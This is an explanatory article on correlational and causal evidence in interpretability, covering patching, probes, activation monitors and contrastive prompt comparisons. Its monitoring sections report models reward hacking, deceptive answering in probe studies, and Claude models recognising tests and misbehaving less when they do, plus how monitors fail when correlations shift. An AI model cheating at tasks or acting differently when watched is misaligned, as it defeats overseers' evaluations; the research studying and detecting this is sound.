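# Correlational and Causal Evidence for Circuits in Language Models: Comparing Contrasting Prompts, and Where It Fails

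## What it means for part of a model to cause a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Much of the work concerns language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. Researchers typically identify a few internal parts of a model as responsible for some ability, such as recalling a capital city or refusing a harmful request.

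Evidence that part of a model causes a behaviour can be correlational or causal. Researchers can run the model on many prompts, record its internal activity and look for a part whose activity correlates with the behaviour. They can also alter the part and see whether the behaviour changes. Correlations are easy to collect because they only require ordinary runs of the model, but a part's activity can correlate perfectly with a behaviour even if the part contributes nothing to it. Altering the part addresses this problem but introduces others.

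### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. Much of the vocabulary for their internal parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses it almost unchanged.

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

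$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Information therefore moves from one word to another through the heads. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token that could come next.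 A higher logit means a more probable token, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits.

Here, a component is any part of a model that researchers can measure or alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces on a given prompt.

Because every addition stays in the stream unless something later cancels it, a component can affect any component in any later layer. We can represent this as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a small part of that graph, though definitions differ slightly on what else it has to be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it a sparse subgraph "responsible for a given behavior". "Responsible" is a causal word, and *From Approximation to Emergence*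 (2026) makes the causal claim explicit by including "under specified interventions" in its definition. On that reading, researchers must say what they altered and what happened in order to show that they have found a circuit.

### Two prompts that differ in one name

The most studied example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and it can be solved by choosing whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

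The measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

Changing the repeated name to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build their prompts for this task in the same way, so that both are ordinary sentences of the task with opposite answers. Two prompts form a contrastive pair if they differ only in the property under study and the model behaves differently on them. A Northeastern course page on causal localization, *Week 5*, adds that length and sentence structure should stay the same. "France" can replace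 "Germany", but "The United States of America" can't, because it is longer.

The components a comparison can find depend on how the prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to change a sentence that names two people and then repeats one name as the giver of a drink. Making the other person the giver reveals components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. Making a third person the giver ("Alice gave a drink to") removes the repetition, so it reveals components that respond to a repeated name.

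Differences between the two runs are also easy to find. The prompt in the running example has 14 tokens, and the changed name is the tenth. Attention heads in GPT-2 use only the current and earlier positions, so everything at the first nine positions is identical in both runs. At each of the remaining five, all 144 heads may produce different outputs, giving 720 possible differences, not counting the MLP layers. Most of these outputs could differ without affecting the answer much.

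### A model with three components

A toy model small enough to work by hand shows how this goes wrong. Let $y$ be Mary's logit minus John's, in that order for both prompts, so that a positive $y$ means "Mary" and a negative one "John". The model has components $A$, $B$ and $C$, and its output is

$$y = A \times C.$$

Components $A$ and $B$ are both $+1$ on the prompt where John gives the drink and both $-1$ on the prompt where Mary gives it. $C$ is always 3, and nothing in the model uses $B$. The output $y$ is therefore 3 on the first prompt and $-3$ on the second, which is the right answer each time. The last two columns show $y$ after altering one component on the first prompt, where it would otherwise be 3.

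| Component | "John gave" | "Mary gave" | $y$ with its value from the other prompt | $y$ with the component set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| $B$ | +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| $C$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Recorded activations alone can't distinguish $A$ from $B$, because both correlate perfectly with the output and both differ by 2 between the prompts. But flipping $A$ changes the output from 3 to $-3$, so the model answers "John" when it should answer "Mary", while changing $B$ has no effect.

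$C$ is the opposite case. Its activation is the same on both prompts, so a search for differences would miss it. But deleting $C$ removes the behaviour, because $y$ becomes zero on both prompts and the model no longer prefers either name. Patching, which means copying $C$'s activation from one prompt to the other, doesn't reveal this effect either, because it replaces a 3 with a 3.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a realistic example. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish one leader from the other. It will miss any component that makes the answer a country, because both prompts call for a country. So a contrastive pair can point to a component that does nothing and miss one that the behaviour requires, and both happen in the toy model.

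### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) glosses as seeing, doing and imagining. The first level, association, concerns what we can learn about $Y$ by observing $X$, written $p(y \mid x)$. The second, intervention, concerns what happens to $Y$ if we set $X$ to a value, written $p(y \mid do(x))$. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what $Y$ would have been in a past case if $X$ had been different, given the values $X$ and $Y$ actually took.

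The toy model shows why the *do* matters. If the two prompts are equally common, $p(y=3)$ is one half. Observing $B=+1$ raises this probability to $p(y=3 \mid B=+1) = 1$, but setting $B$ to $+1$ leaves it at $p(y=3 \mid do(B=+1)) = 1/2$. For $A$, both probabilities equal 1. Observing $C=3$ gives no information about $y$, although $do(C=0)$ gives $y=0$ every time.

Northeastern's course page defines the average causal effect as the expected output under one setting of a component minus the expected output under another. Changing $A$ from $-1$ to $+1$ has an effect of $3-(-3)=6$, and the same change to $B$ has none. A causal effect is always relative to a measure and a set of prompts. With $C$ left at 3, the outputs on the two prompts average to zero, and with $C$ deleted both outputs are zero, so the average effect is zero. If each prompt is instead scored by its own right answer minus its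 own wrong one, deleting $C$ lowers the average from 3 to 0.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to interpretability and hold that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. Their running example is a model that refuses some requests. Here $y$ is whether the model refuses, $h$ is its internal state at some layer, $\tilde h$ is a value the researcher substitutes for $h$, and $x_0$ is one particular prompt.

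| Level | What the researcher examines | Typical methods | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | probes, logs of activations, attention maps | refusal can be predicted from this layer | this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ against $p(y)$ | patching, ablation, steering | changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | this is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
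| Counterfactual | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ | tests tied to a single run | on this prompt, the change would have produced a refusal | the same holds for other prompts |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. If a probe predicts the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, Joshi and colleagues would allow the statement that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there, because the model's computation may never use that information. In the toy model, a probe on $B$ would be 100% accurate.

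One example of an intervention uses head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero). Suppose we replace the head's activation with the one from a prompt with the names swapped. If this moves the answer towards the other name, the head contributes causally to the task under those conditions. This test doesn't show whether other heads could do the same job, and so whether any circuit is unique.

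The counterfactual level is harder to define. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching carries out only the second step.

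For activations, this seems stricter than necessary. The weights and the prompt determine every number a transformer computes up to the logits, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced seems to answer the question directly. In the toy model, for example, if $A$ had been $-1$ on the first prompt, $y$ would have been $-3$. The objection is stronger when the variable is a concept such as refusal or location, because then someone has to say which part of the activations *is* that concept and what should stay the same when it changes. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that when patching and true counterfactuals coincide is an open question.

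They also checked how closely the field's wording follows these levels, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that can be read as stronger than the method behind it. Most of these described patching results in the language of the third level, with verbs like "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit". The figure calls for caution because language models did most of the classifying, and a claim hedged with "may" counted at full strength. When the researchers excused claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or a "the", the share fell to 47.0%. They present this as a finding about vocabulary and say it doesn't show that the underlying results are unreliable.

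### How a confounder arises inside a network

The toy model leaves one thing unexplained: why should $B$ track the output at all, if nothing reads it? Add a fourth component, $D$, in an earlier layer. $D$ is $+1$ when the repeated name is John and $-1$ when it is Mary, and both $A$ and $B$ simply copy it. The influences then run

$$B \leftarrow D \rightarrow A \rightarrow y.$$

$D$ is a confounder, a common cause of what we observe and the outcome we want to explain. Joshi and colleagues describe the same situation for refusal, where a layer may predict refusal very well only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the later layer's activations and the refusal.

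Every later layer can read what an early component adds to the residual stream, so some of the components that read it may use it for something that doesn't affect the answer, such as keeping track of who the subject is for a later sentence.

Contrastive pairs do not remove the problem, even though they intervene on the input. Changing "John" to "Mary" shows that the name causes the changes in both the answer and $B$, but not whether $B$ lies on the causal path from the name to the answer. More pairs of the same kind would not help. The usual statistical remedy is to hold the confounder constant and check whether the correlation remains, but that is impossible here because neither $A$ nor $B$ varies when $D$ is held constant.

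Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, encountered this problem in medical models that answer questions about images and can be misled by a false sentence in the accompanying text. They argue that ranking heads by how active they are mixes a head's real effect on the answer with the effect of anything that influences both the head's activity and the answer, such as an ambiguous image. They instead run the model again without the misleading sentence, save the activation, and insert it into the run that has the sentence. Setting an activation by hand cuts the arrows leading into it, because its value no longer depends on anything earlier in that run, while everything downstream is computed as usual. Setting $B$ this way removes its link to $D$, so its correlation with $y$ disappears and the output stays at 3.

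Zhu and colleagues conclude that any remaining change in the answer must come from the conflict between text and image, as it passes through that head. This goes further than the cut arrows justify. An activation saved from another run includes everything the head was carrying in that run, so the experiment shows that the activation affects the answer but not which part of its content is responsible.

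## Reading a model's state with probes and monitors

Researchers usually find out what an activation contains by training a probe. Suppose they want to predict whether a statement is true. They collect statements whose truth they know, run the model on each one and save the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Each statement gives a vector $a$ and a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

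$$\hat y = \sigma(w^\top a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to bring the probabilities as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The language model doesn't change. If an activation had only two numbers, and training gave $w=(1.5,-1)$ and $b=-1$, then the activation $(2,1)$ would give a total of $3-1-1=1$ and a probability of 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probability rises as an activation moves along it.

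Researchers then test the probe on statements it has not seen. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) probes for the answers to questions about cause and effect, and keeps each question and its reversed version on the same side of the train-test split so that the test set contains no near copy of a training question. Researchers report either accuracy or the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

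The same calculation becomes a monitor when it runs alongside the model. The model already computes the activation, so scoring it takes little extra computation. A program stops the model or alerts a reviewer if the score exceeds a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such probes, which detect in real time when a model is earning a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that "accompanies" the cheating. This is a claim about correlation, which may be enough for a monitor.

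Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. When the behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 runs it flags 90 bad ones and 999 good ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

### Two early warnings

A probe with a high test score may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this with control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on random labels. These labels are unrelated to what the model represents, so any accuracy on them comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. When Ding and Zhang ran such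 a control with shuffled labels, their real probes scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher.

Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the property. A probe on component $B$ in the toy model would pass easily, even though $B$ copies the repeated name and affects nothing. $B$ has only two values, so the probe can't fit random labels, but it predicts the answer perfectly.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by deleting what the probe has found. In the simplest version, with $\hat w$ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the activation with

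$$\tilde a = a - (\hat w^\top a)\,\hat w,$$

which removes everything along that direction, and lets the model carry on. If the behaviour stays the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction. For the one-number activations of the toy model this just means setting a component to zero, which changes the output for $A$ but not for $B$.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Decodability is Not Causality* that Elazar and colleagues found a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property it detects matters to the task. Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the model's representations, but Canby and colleagues (2025) require the deletion to be complete and selective. If the property survives in another direction, the model may still use it. If the deletion also removes unrelated information, the model's behaviour may change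 because of that loss instead.

### Features that weigh heavily in a probe but do little

Tiwari and colleagues applied the same idea to the parts of a probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements with an instruction to respond deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a truth direction that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024. At layer 20, it separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

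To take the probe apart they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$ and is active at strength $f_i$, the activation is roughly $\sum_i f_i d_i$, and the probe's score splits up in the same way:

$$w^\top a \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w^\top d_i$, the weight the probe gives to the feature. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which is how fast that preference changes with the feature's strength. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the overlap stayed between 11% and 14%.

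They then deleted sets of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

The contrast is weaker than 27% against 6% suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features, averaging over five random seeds:

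| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and strength together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set of features that flipped the most answers was chosen using both the probe and how strongly each feature was active. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. So this probe picks out something that affects the answer, but the features with the largest weights are not necessarily responsible. The features with the highest gradients did no better. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be quite different from the effect of deleting a feature altogether.

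The shared features may also have little to do with deception. In a run on 800 statements, deleting these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards "True" whatever the statement is. Tiwari and colleagues accept that their experiment does not identify a mechanism for deception, and it covers mainly one model, one layer and one task.

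### Activations that matter but are hard to read

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer they trained to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It also has a CLS token, which collects information from the patches and which the model uses to produce its final answer. Unlike the tokens in GPT-2, every patch can draw on every other one.

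Huang and Chang compared an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy that lacked B. In the middle layers, they copied the activation at A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although A was in both images, so the activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image. But linear probes on object patches in these layers recovered the total count poorly.

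The results reversed in the last layers. Probes on the object patches were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches no longer changed the answer, presumably because little or nothing still passed from them to the CLS token. Probes on the CLS token were over 90% accurate by the middle layers, yet copying it changed the answer only near the end. Huang and Chang suggest that the patches were still adding information to the CLS token between those layers, and report the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

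A low probe score is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because an activation can influence the output and still be hard to read. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can express, and the model may store the count in another form. The probe may also be trained to predict the wrong quantity. In a test with three objects, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation into an image from which they had removed the two squares, and the model's count rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This is consistent with the activation carrying a rough hint of other objects rather than the total. Too little data may also have contributed, since the probes had about 750 training images and each activation has 768 numbers, although the same amount of data was enough in the last layers.

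### Whether readability comes first in training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports that, as a model trains, its representations become readable before they become causal. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of task. At each point, Xun trained a probe, then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the activation, and measured whether the model's preference for the right answer grew. For comparison, Xun also added vectors of the same size in random directions.

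The probes were already almost perfect at step 1,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes. In four of the other five, it made the right answer less likely. The one positive result, at step 8,000 in the largest model, had disappeared by step 16,000. If the effects of random pushes are roughly normally distributed, chance would produce about two exceptions in 48.

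The directions became readable, but no model showed an effect at the end of training, so as far as this test goes, they never became causal. The results therefore don't support the claim that directions become readable before they become causal. Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about how the timing depends on model size and on training, were both indeterminate.

Both halves of the comparison are open to doubt. A probe that is nearly perfect at step 1,000, when the model's answers are close to guesswork, may be picking up the wording of the prompts, which even an untrained network passes along. Xun reports no results for untrained models that would test this. The push is also hard to compare across training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the usual size at first and less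 than half of it by the end. Xun says that stronger pushes had no effect either, but doesn't state how strong they were. The study is better evidence for Xun's other conclusion, that a probe can read information from a model accurately even when pushing along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's answers.

### When a correlation is enough

A monitor only has to predict, so a probe can be useful even when its direction doesn't control the model's answer, as Ding and Zhang's experiment shows. They asked eight models about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers agreed with the text only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. A probe on the same models' activations, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time.

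They then intervened on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Erasing the probed direction removed 96% of the difference between its predictions on a commonsense question and on the reversed version, while erasing a random direction removed almost none. The model's predictions therefore depend on this direction, but moving activations along it changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. This makes the probe more useful for detecting when an answer contradicts the text than for correcting the model's answers.

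A monitor that relies on a correlation can fail if the correlation changes. In the toy model, a monitor on $B$ predicts the answer perfectly because the earlier component $D$ determines both $B$ and $A$. Suppose further training makes $A$ copy some other component instead. $B$ still tracks the repeated name, but the answer no longer does, so the monitor fails. A monitor on a cause of the answer depends on fewer relationships staying the same. A monitor on $A$ would still work after this change, but it would fail if $C$ went from 3 to $-3$, because the answer would then be the opposite of the one $A$ indicates.

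It can also be hard to know which correlation a probe has learned. Tiwari and colleagues trained a standard logistic probe on their truth task with several strengths of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but of the 30 features that mattered most to the probe without a penalty, only about 4 were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Probes that agree on the training data can therefore depend on different features, and we can't tell from that data which probes will stay accurate on other data. Sahoo and colleagues (2026), whom Tiwari and colleagues cite, found accurate probes that had learned the format of a task rather than the kind of reasoning it involved.

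A random split into training and test data won't catch this, because the same accidental correlation appears in both sets. The test data should break the correlations that the probe might be relying on, for instance by changing the topic or format while keeping the property the same. Ding and Zhang's probe passed such a test when it also worked on questions that contradict common sense. Even so, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

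### Practical success as a test

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge all their tools by whether they work, since a monitor can work without anyone knowing why. They write on behalf of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They recommend trying simple methods such as probes first and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones.

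Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single contrastive pair and only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

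Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointment with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 largely trying to make SAEs reproduce activations more accurately, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They had expected probes built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, because the features are easier to interpret, but their tests showed that this was mostly false.

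One reply, based on the levels of evidence that Joshi and colleagues defend, is that success on the tested prompts doesn't show that an intervention will work on new ones. Proxy tasks are only worth doing if the results carry over to other models and situations. Knowing the mechanism would give some reason to expect that, and much more than a good score alone would. The Sonnet 4.5 example has this weakness, since the higher rate of misbehaviour could be a side effect of altering the activations. Nanda and colleagues themselves call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

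The two positions differ less than they seem to. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark and fail on strategic deception, so they tell researchers to test on different data. They also accept correct predictions about interventions as a proxy task. For monitors, their approach seems better, because a test under changed conditions directly measures what matters, while a plausible story about the mechanism can be wrong, as their own expectation about SAE probes was. But practical success can't establish that a component produces a behaviour, and $B$ would count as a practical success.

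Anthropic's interpretability team now needs both correlational and causal evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less and monitoring their activations matters more. The team also investigates why Claude models misbehaved in particular incidents, and a correlation can suggest a cause but can't confirm it.

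Some newer tools produce text instead of the number a probe gives. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

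## Comparing activations across contrasting prompts

Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe, by subtracting one average activation from another. They write two sets of prompts, one with the property they want to study and one without it. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at a chosen token, usually the last, and subtract the second set's mean from the first's. Then they rank the components by the size of the difference. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of component $j$ on prompt $x$, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the two sets, the contrastive activation difference is

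$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{x \in S^+} a_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{x \in S^-} a_j(x).$$

For the residual stream, the activation is a vector, so the result is a direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. Both prompts in a pair follow the same template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. With $h_\ell$ as the stream at layer $\ell$ and the last token, the direction is

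$$v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}, \qquad \bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_p^+) - h_\ell(x_p^-)\right].$$

Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two means, and dividing by its length leaves only the direction.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) apply the method to single neurons and call it contrastive neuron attribution. They compute $\delta_j$ for every MLP neuron and keep the 0.1% with the largest absolute values. They exclude neurons that are among the most active 0.1% on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts, because these neurons respond to almost any prompt.

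SAE features need one more step because each is active on only a few tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) take a feature's highest activation in each text, $a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$, and compare these maxima between the two sets.

### Raw and standardised differences

Ma and colleagues rank features by Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference by the typical spread within each set:

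$$d_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}}{s_j}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_j^+)^2 + (n_--1)(s_j^-)^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}.$$

Here $s_j^+$ and $s_j^-$ are the standard deviations in the two sets, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of prompts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The two rankings can disagree, as in this example with three prompts in each set:

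| Neuron | With the property | Without it | Raw difference | Spread $s$ | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 4, 14, 24 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2, 2.5, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Neuron 1 has the larger raw difference, but neuron 2 has the larger $d$ because its values in the two sets don't overlap.

Neither number measures a neuron's effect on the output. The raw difference depends on an arbitrary scale. If we doubled a neuron's activation and halved its outgoing weights, the model would compute the same thing, but the raw difference would double. Cohen's $d$ wouldn't change, but it can be large even when the difference is tiny, if activations vary little within each set of prompts. It also ignores pairing. If the prompts in the table are matched in order, neuron 1 is exactly 6 higher in every pair, and its low $d$ comes entirely from variation between pairs.

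### Why the result is only a list of candidates

In the toy model, this ranking would select $B$, which does nothing, and miss $C$, which is equally active on both prompts but necessary for the answer.

Comparing contrasting prompts misses components that are equally active on both, and researchers can use this to exclude components they aren't looking for. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies questions that a model answers in two steps, and changes only whether the answer should be a capital or a calling code. The comparison finds components that respond to the type of answer and leaves out those that carry the intermediate fact, which stays the same.

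A direction can also track a property reliably without explaining what the model does. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They built a direction for Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated the two situations even in new prompts written by a different model. Across all prompts, bets were about 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation further along the direction. When they controlled for the topic, the amounts and other features of the prompt, this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within pairs, the change along the direction had almost no correlation with the change in the bet (0.07) or in the model's risk rating (0.001).

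Herring and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to behave as assistants. The base models contain neurons that activate differently on two kinds of prompt, much as the tuned models do, but altering those neurons in the base models doesn't change the corresponding behaviour. Base models rarely show that behaviour, so there is less to change. Even so, a large difference in activation doesn't guarantee that altering the neurons will have the same effect in both models.

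The subtraction also picks up everything else that differs between the sets. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning that earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that earned a low one. The high-reward pieces had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the low-reward ones, and 99% of them put the final answer in a box, against 69%. A classifier given only the text, without the model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out examples. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete rather than how good the reasoning is.

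Position can also be a confound. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a longer text. Of these features, 21 were active almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request. Only the plain requests started at the first position, so the comparison had mostly found markers of position. Steering with these 21 features still improved the model's defences, so a feature can be useful for control without representing the property researchers were looking for.

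### Testing supposed reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE features that researchers had linked to reasoning actually track it. Researchers often find such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are typical of these solutions, so a feature that only detects one of these words would rank highly.

Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased.

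They compared ordinary web text with each of two reasoning datasets, one of difficult maths problems with worked solutions and one of general questions. From each source they sampled 1,000 texts, cut into pieces of 64 tokens. They ran the comparison in 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a dataset, across six open models. In each configuration they took the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates. In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the features separated the two kinds of text.

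They then identified the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into web text. In the simplest version, they put three tokens in front of a 64-token text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and classified each feature by the largest increase in activation that any of the eight produced, again measured by Cohen's $d$.

| Configurations | Features with a large increase ($d \geq 0.8$) | Features with any increase ($d \geq 0.2$) |
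|---|---|---|
| 14 main configurations | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |
| Two other ways of ranking features | 59–65% | 95–96% |

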